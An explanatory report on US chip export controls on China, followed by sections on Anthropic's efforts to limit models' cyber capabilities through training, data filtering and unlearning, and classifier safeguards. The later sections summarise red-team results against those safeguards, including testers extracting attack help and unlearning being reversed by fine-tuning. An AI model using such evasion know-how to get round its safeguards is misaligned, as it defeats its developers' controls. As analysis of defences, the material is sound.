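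A shortage of chips may have given DeepSeek a stronger incentive to get more out of each one. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not specify which constraints, though the American ban on further H800 sales is an obvious candidate. They add that the largest AI companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance in China, had clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. With eight times as many H800s, DeepSeek could have trained a larger model or run many more experiments, even with slow links. But DeepSeek also presents low cost as an aim in its own right, so the controls don't fully explain its frugality.

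The evidence best fits a moderate handicap. The slower links used up some computing power and a lot of skilled work, but the chips were still good enough for Chinese companies to train leading models.

### The ban and the chips already in China

In October 2023 the United States replaced the link-speed test with limits on computing speed and on computing speed per square millimetre of chip, so Nvidia could no longer make a fast chip comply by slowing its links. DIGITIMES reported that both the A800 and the H800 exceeded the new limits. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, about a year after the A800 appeared.

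A ban on new sales does not remove the chips a country already has. When some companies complained that the 2022 rule took effect too quickly, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. Yet the bureau left the A800 legal for about a year and the H800 for more than half a year, which gave AI companies plenty of time to buy chips that it later judged too capable.

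The size of the resulting stockpile is uncertain. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, reported that the new rule put more than $5 billion of Chinese orders at risk. That figure measures how much more the buyers wanted, not how many chips they had already received.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how long such a stock can remain useful. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s that had probably reached China before the United States announced the ban, and published it more than a year after the announcement. Training took about 57 days, so the same chips could have trained six models of that size in a year.

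But a stockpile doesn't grow, and it falls further behind as manufacturers release better chips. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said Tencent would have to look for Chinese alternatives to the H100 and H800, according to Fortune (2023). When they wrote the 2022 rule, American officials had hoped to avoid pushing Chinese companies toward Chinese chips.

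## The H20 chip and the end of Nvidia's sales to China

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to the A800 and H800 in October 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory. Chinese companies could buy it without an American licence until April 2025. After that, first American and then Chinese officials blocked it. By the end of 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping even the much stronger H200 to China, though the United States was willing to license it.

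### The limits of October 2023

The new rule used two measures. Total processing performance, which BIS had already used in 2022, is computing speed multiplied by bit length. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip fell under the controls if it met both conditions in any row of the table. The table combines figures from Export Compliance Daily and a legal alert, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

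| Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The first row kept the 2022 computing limit but dropped the link-speed test. BIS added the lower limits because weaker chips were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quoted the agency.

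The density limits were meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a banned chip into several legal ones. Suppose Nvidia had cut an H100 into seven equal pieces. Each would have had a total processing performance of about 2,260, well under 4,800, and a buyer could have wired them back together. But each piece would have been as dense as the original, so the second row would have covered it. Chips that scored below 1,600 were exempt at any density. BIS apparently accepted that buyers might link very large numbers of small chips, which is slow and expensive.

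According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the classification also depended on whether the manufacturer had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, just as it would for the parent.

### Working out the H20's score

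Nvidia's published specifications give the speed of each chip, and both chips have an area of about 814 square millimetres.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 15,824 / 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 / 814 = 2.9 |

The H100 scored more than three times the first limit. The H20 scored 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 limit. Because its score was between 1,600 and 2,400, its density also had to be below 3.2, and it was.

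A smaller chip of the same speed would have exceeded the density limit. At 700 square millimetres, the H20 would have had a density of 3.4 and needed a licence. The rule therefore pushed Nvidia to use a large, expensive piece of silicon and leave most of its computing power unused.

The H20 was weakened much more than the H800, which had kept the H100's speed for AI calculations. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train DeepSeek-V3 in the same time as it did with 2,048 H800s, assuming it could use them equally efficiently. Nvidia did restore the fast links between chips that the H800 had lost, since BIS no longer measured them.

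### What the measure missed

Neither measure counted memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes and can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, while the standard H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads 3,350 a second. Memory often matters more than computing speed for running a finished model (inference).

A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do about two operations with each weight. Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte:

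1. The H20 needs 70 / 4,000 of a second, or 17.5 thousandths, to read the weights.
2. The calculation is 140 billion operations. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so this takes only about half a thousandth of a second.
3. The H100 calculates almost seven times faster but needs 20.9 thousandths of a second for the reading.

If the chips compute while reading from memory, the weakened H20 is faster for a single user than the full H100, generating about 57 tokens a second compared with about 48.

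This advantage disappears on a busy service. A chip can read the weights once and use them for many users' next tokens, but it has to calculate separately for each user. In this example, the H20's calculations take as long as its reading once it serves about 37 users together, compared with about 295 for the H100. Reading a long prompt also favours the H100, because the chip handles many of the prompt's tokens at once. So the H20 was a good chip for some inference, a mediocre one for the rest and a poor one for most training. It did have one growing use in training, because developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and much of that work is generating the attempts, which is inference.

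The government could defend its choice of computing speed as the measure, because it worried most about China training leading models, and computing speed is a reasonable guide to a chip's usefulness for training. But BIS had made the same kind of mistake a year earlier with link speed.

### Banned, taxed and unwanted

American officials at first presented the H20 as a success. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had overseen the rule, said American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" like the H20 to China, while keeping their best ones for the United States and its allies.

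On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's statement to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which the 2023 rule had counted. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy.

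The ban lasted three months. In July, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration told the company it could resume sales. In August it announced that the US Treasury would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's rival AMD got the same terms for its reduced chip, the MI308. The fee did not change what a buyer could do with the H20, so it did not make the chip any safer to sell than it had been in April. If the chip was already safe enough then, Nvidia had lost billions for little reason.

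Then the Chinese government turned against the chip. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did, and nobody has published evidence of one. The suspicion was understandable, because members of the US Congress were proposing that exported AI chips report their location. It also suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Officials soon discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

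Most customers for 40-bit encryption had simply accepted it. With the H20, the government of the target country told its companies to look elsewhere.

### The H200, an older chip at full strength

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, which Nvidia had designed for customers everywhere and had not weakened for export. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Its total processing performance is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's and over three times the threshold for requiring an export licence.

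The H200 was a full-strength chip, but an older one. Nvidia had since released a faster generation, Blackwell, which the United States still banned from sale to China. Washington had moved from allowing China to buy a deliberately weakened new chip to allowing it to buy the last generation's best one, which was a large improvement for Chinese companies.

From January 2026, American officials reviewed each application separately. The government's share rose to 25%, which it collected as a tariff by routing the Taiwanese-made chips through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May, the government had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

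In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that the quantity of chips shipped to China was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The obstacle was now the Chinese government, whose state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase.

The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. Chinese regulators wanted most of these to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them. Officials also wanted companies to train their models on the few H200s they got and run the models on Chinese processors.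 That division is sensible for a government whose own chips are weak, because weak chips are better suited to inference than to training.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already cleared US export controls and were waiting for Chinese import approval.

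### The halt of 17 November

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H20 and H200. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If an H200 cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong probably had no buyer yet.

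Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's refusal would be enough to explain it, since Nvidia had little reason to ship more chips when the warehouse was already full. But Nvidia was also under political pressure. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", which fits either explanation.

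Despite the halt, Nvidia was still taking orders from China for the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful card for professional desktop computers that American rules allow. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, and that Chinese orders totaled more than six million. Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. It warned partners that they might get 5% to 10% of their orders, and by November the estimate had dropped to about 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

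Buyers had been much less keen on an earlier card, the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia had also weakened to meet American rules. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, explains that Chinese companies had held out, hoping Washington would allow something stronger. By late 2026 they had largely lost that hope and were short of computing power. They planned to use the new cards mainly for inference. Demand for a weakened version evidently depends on what else buyers expect to be able to get, as well as on what the product can do.

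### Smuggling

Some buyers got banned chips anyway, though outsiders know little about how many. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Prices also suggest that the controls, Beijing's as well as Washington's, were keeping many chips out of China. AsiaOne reported that at the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. If smugglers could have brought in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, prices would not have tripled. However, a well-funded laboratory that needed a few hundred chips could still afford them.

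Megaspeed is the best-known suspected case of diversion. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore's government has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to customers that include Chinese companies, which could be legal even if the suspected diversion was not.

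### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by sending its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia and receiving the trained weights over the internet. No chip enters China, and until November 2026 American controls mostly covered physical shipments.

Renting has probably given Chinese companies far more computing power than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power available to China remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. It forecast, before the new American rule, that this would rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

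BIS released that rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It had a new purpose, to stop customers from getting round the limits on shipments "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", in the words of BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how it works:

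- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Significant means a combined total processing performance of more than 12,000,000. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.
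- Centres that already serve such customers above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for these chips, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is high.

A combined score of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 each. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined score of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre would need a licence to rent a cluster even half that size to a Chinese company.

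The counting method makes the rule stricter for training than for inference. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in every one. It could use all of them to answer users' questions without linking the data centres. To train one large model on all of them, it would have to link the data centres, and BIS would then count the chips together. Customers may also hide who owns them, since the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Two weeks after the rule took effect, it was still unclear how much renting it would prevent.

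### Dependence or assistance

People who favour selling reduced or older chips to China make three arguments. The first is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for its CUDA software, which makes it hard for them to switch to another supplier. The second is that Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The third is that the income pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the restrictions cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to zero.

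Opponents answer that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, so selling it to them removes their main handicap. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that US exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The effect of selling American chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to them. Nvidia's shipments take customers from Huawei if Huawei has chips it cannot sell, but they increase China's total supply if Huawei already sells everything it can make.

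The evidence from 2026 points to the second case. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. A hardware study by Epoch AI traced the shortage mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. Nvidia had 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026, a gap the study expected to narrow to 11 times in 2028. The six million orders for a desktop card also suggest that Chinese companies wanted more chips than all their suppliers combined could provide.

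The H20's memory now looks like a larger concession than it seemed in 2023. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but Nvidia could keep selling H20s, each with 96 gigabytes of that memory, there for another four months.

### Huawei's largest site

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest in China, with the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite pictures to identify which buildings were running and public documents to work out what was in them. They estimated that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

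Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and its cost at $6.4 billion. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had more than seven times the site's computing power, and the three million in CFR's example would have had 37 times as much as the site. Chinese companies were already renting about 12 times the site's capacity abroad.

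These figures are estimates, since Epoch inferred the power supply partly from cooling equipment and assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use. They also cover only one site, while Huawei has other data centres and Chinese internet companies own many Nvidia chips. But an error of a third or a half would not change the conclusion that, in late 2026, China could not replace the chips it was turning away.

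China's government still turned the chips away. Opponents of sales can take this as proof that the dependence argument fails, because a country that foresees dependence can refuse to buy. Supporters can reply that Beijing would not have worried about dependence unless the dependence were real, and that three years of American bans and reversals gave Beijing good reason to worry. Both are probably right. The strategy might have worked better if Washington had sold the same chips on the same terms for a decade, but after April 2025 no Chinese company could count on that.

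### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Software is still a good reason to prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicted that Chinese developers would keep training on Western chips for at least a few years when they could get them, and said they could otherwise use Chinese chips at a higher cost.

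Chinese developers have begun to switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips, mostly for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips already ran popular models and were starting to be used in training. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia, so the move is a loss for Nvidia and evidence against the idea that developers would find CUDA too hard to leave.

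It is less clear how well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's in training. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that was technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips are already good enough for large training runs, and the main problem is that there are too few of them.

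The H20 might have slowed this change if it had stayed on sale. It was strongest at inference, which Chinese developers are now moving to Huawei first, and it ran the software they already knew. Selling it would also have given them more capacity to serve users and generate training data. American officials therefore had a reason to allow sales if they cared most about limiting Huawei's growth, and a reason to ban them if they cared most about limiting China's total computing power. The administration acted on both concerns within four months of 2025, and Chinese companies ended the year with fewer Nvidia chips and a stronger reason to write software for Huawei's.

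## Training a model to be weaker at one thing

Nvidia weakened its export chips by slowing the links between them or leaving some of their computing power unused. A language model has no separate part for hacking, so a developer that wants to make one worse at hacking has to change what it learns. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, but did not describe the method or say how well it worked.

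### The model Anthropic held back

Nine days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model it was holding back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, explained that Mythos Preview could find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write working attacks on them with very little human help. Defenders could use these skills to fix flaws before anyone exploited them, but if everybody had the model, attackers could use the same skills.

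Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. It monitored their requests but did not block any, so that defenders could use the model fully.

Bathgate reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. No earlier model had completed the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder to attack. According to Anthropic's own report, outside testers found that the model could not complete a similar attack on a simulated industrial system. Bathgate could not remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its own leading models, as Anthropic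 had tried to do with Opus 4.7.

### How much of the gap was deliberate

The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and with Mythos Preview. The programming scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, and the rest from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw in a real program from a description of the flaw. In the Firefox test, a model has to turn crashes in an old version of the browser, with some of its defences removed, into a working attack.

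| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (general programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full working attack | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming than Opus 4.6 but no better at hacking. In general programming, it closed about 45% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If its hacking had improved by the same proportion, it would have scored about 78% on CyberGym. It scored 73%, ten points below Mythos Preview, so the deliberate reduction might explain about half of that difference. The other half would come from Opus 4.7 being less capable overall.

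Its successor, Opus 4.8, provides a check on this estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 mentions no attempt to reduce the model's skills in its accounts of training and cyber tests. Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 on nearly every test of general ability. It scored 78.8% on CyberGym and produced a working Firefox attack in 8.8% of attempts. Without the reduction, Opus 4.7 would probably have done no better than that, so the reduction would account for at most about 6 of the 10 points on CyberGym and 8 of the 70 on Firefox. Nearly all of the Firefox gap arose because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model.

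The true effect may be smaller still. According to the blog post *Opus 4.7 two red bars*, Opus 4.7 also did 4.4 points worse than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and Anthropic had not said it was trying to reduce that skill. CyberGym scores also seem to depend on how the test is run, since Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 at 67% in the Mythos Preview report and at 74% nine days later.

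Blocking requests made a far larger difference than training did. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards that came with Opus 4.7, the model's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and it made no progress in any of the Firefox attempts.

### Leaving material out, or removing it later

A developer can take a capability out of a model's weights in two main ways. The first, data filtering, removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. The developer has to choose which documents to remove before the most expensive stage of training begins, and correcting a mistake may mean restarting training.

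Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. A leading method, circuit breaking, works roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects one set of texts about the dangerous subject and another set of harmless ones.
2. It records the pattern of numbers that each text produces inside the model.
3. It trains the model further, so that harmless texts still produce their old patterns but dangerous ones produce patterns unrelated to the old ones.

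Training an existing model to be weaker at one thing costs much less than training a new model, but it may not remove the knowledge. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them mostly intact. Earlier methods for making such changes permanent failed within several hundred steps of further training.

This weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot fall back on blocking requests.

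### Models that never learned the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering lasts longer. The team came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text. For the others, the team removed documents related to biological weapons:

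1. A larger model read 24,453 documents about risky biology and drew up a list of key terms.
2. A simple program searched all the training text for these terms. About 92% of documents in the main stage of training contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. The strict filter removed all the rest. A milder one did the same in the main stage, but in the short final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only those that the classifier judged dangerous.

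The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team tested what the models had lost with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of the original questions right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge somewhat more.

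The team found that the filtered models kept their other abilities, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology, everyday reasoning or understanding a long passage.

It is still unknown how much further training would restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models were still resistant. That was more than ten times as much training as models protected by unlearning could withstand. Circuit breaking also wore off when the team trained models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use, but the filtered models regained none of the knowledge this way.

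This is a strong result against a casual user, but the longest test took only about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could train for much longer, and a government laboratory may have better texts to train on.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When the team gave a filtered model a paper's abstract, it could answer questions about the contents well. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool may not need much help from the model. They also suggest that a developer could make use of this weakness by keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. The same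 weights would then serve as both the weakened and the full version.

The team had less success with false information. They rewrote the risky documents to contain errors and trained models on them, hoping to bury the real facts, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

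These models were far smaller than Mythos Preview, and the tests measured only factual knowledge, which is just part of what somebody would need to make a weapon. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from other things it had learned.

### Skills that attackers and defenders share

The main objection to removing capabilities is that dangerous and useful skills overlap. Someone fixing a flaw in a program first has to find it, as does an attacker. The difference between harmful and harmless work is also gradual. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 report describes computer worms as almost always harmful, writing attack code as risky but sometimes legitimate, and searching for flaws as commonly harmless. All three depend on the ability to read and write programs, which is one of the main things Anthropic's customers pay for. A model trained without any texts on security would probably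 write less secure programs as well.

People who filter biological data can reply that they remove something much narrower. Few users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and a model without it can still program, write and reason. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* support this.

But biology has the same problem on a smaller scale. One of the six topics in the team's test is the altered viruses that carry gene therapies. Filters also remove harmless documents by mistake. The strict filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of training and the milder one 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list of key terms had flagged.

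The reply still works for facts. A model that has never read about a particular experiment can't easily deduce its result. But hacking depends more on skill than on facts, and a model can acquire much of that skill by becoming a better programmer.

### What happened to the reduction

Opus 4.7 was the strongest public Claude model for six weeks, until Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most cyber tasks, though still far behind Mythos Preview.

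Anthropic described a different approach for its next models. It said that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, was not optimised for cyber tasks and that any skill it had likely came from its general capabilities. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released on 24 July, that it had not deliberately trained that model on cybersecurity tasks either. Leaving out this training is a weaker measure than filtering, because a model can still learn about security from the ordinary text and programs in its training data.

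Opus 5 became very good at cyber tasks anyway. Anthropic tested how often its models could find a flaw in widely used open-source software without hints. With safeguards off, Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of the targets. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than four months earlier, had reached 76.7%. Mythos 5, the full version of Fable 5, reached 80%.

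Opus 5 was much less good at turning flaws into attacks:

| Model | Working Firefox attacks in 250 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 |
| Opus 5 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 |

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic attributed this shortfall to a deliberate choice not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. The explanation is plausible, since Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability, while Opus 4.7 never came close to matching Mythos Preview. But Opus 5 was also a somewhat weaker model overall, and the time allowed may have mattered too. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that on another test of writing attacks, Opus 5 started strongly with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours.

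A model that finds flaws well but exploits them less well is close to what a defender would want. Even so, Opus 5 produced more than 40 times as many working Firefox attacks as the model Anthropic had tried to weaken three months earlier. Anthropic therefore gave it much the same safeguards as Fable 5. The one exception was that Opus 5 would search source code for flaws, as programmers need to do when they check their own work. It would still refuse to search finished programs without their source code, which is more often a step towards an attack.

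## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two levels of access

With Opus 4.7, Anthropic had tried to weaken the model itself. On 9 June 2026 it released a much stronger model under two names, with identical weights. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers stop it from answering certain kinds of requests. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those classifiers switched off, and Anthropic offered it first to the software defenders who already had Mythos Preview. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a customer could not get Mythos 5 by paying more.

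### How Opus 4.8 comes to answer

Fable 5's new classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. Anthropic describes what happens to a cybersecurity request:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the patterns of numbers inside Fable 5 as it works, screens all traffic.
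2. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained to recognise harmful exchanges.
3. That model decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's verdict into account.
4. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

The second model reads only what the probe flags, so the check takes much less compute than it would on all traffic. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges, then kept adding attacks from its own automated attackers. Most of the examples were long tasks in which an AI model works on its own, since those make large-scale abuse possible.

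For companies that connect their own software to Fable 5, the request instead fails by default with a reason, and the company has to arrange for another model to take over. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on this data.

### The gap the classifiers have to hold

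A blocked user can still use Opus 4.8, so the classifiers withhold only Mythos's advantage over that model. The table gives scores from Anthropic's reports on Fable 5 and on its successor, Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Anthropic tested the Mythos models with their safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% | Not reported |
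| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw that crashes a program, without hints | 61.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: takes control of what the program does next | 0 targets | 13 targets | 17 targets |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards a working attack, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| Firefox: writes a full working attack | 8.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The gap is fairly small for finding flaws and very large for turning them into attacks. It grew between June and September because Mythos improved while Opus 4.8 remained the fallback for cybersecurity.

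The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in a simulated attack on a company network, which the model completed in six of ten attempts. The institute judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. No model the institute had tested could complete a similar simulation that added some basic defences, and neither simulation had people defending the network.

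When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. But nobody in that test tried to get past the classifiers.

Other tests measured how well the safeguards withstood attack. An automated attacker, which could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual, looser safeguards. In a public contest, people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, but could not automate their attempts. About 100,000 attempts produced two successes, each limited to a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

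The AI Security Institute got further, and within a few hours its testers had a method that got answers to single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack. The testers did not get a complete long attack before Fable 5 went on sale.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That should be enough to stop most criminals, who have easier options. A government agency can spend months attacking the classifiers, so stopping it depends on Anthropic noticing the attempt and updating them in time.

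In a longer test, Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours and got no working attack from it alone. The testers obtained four working attacks by combining its answers with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

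### The safety margin

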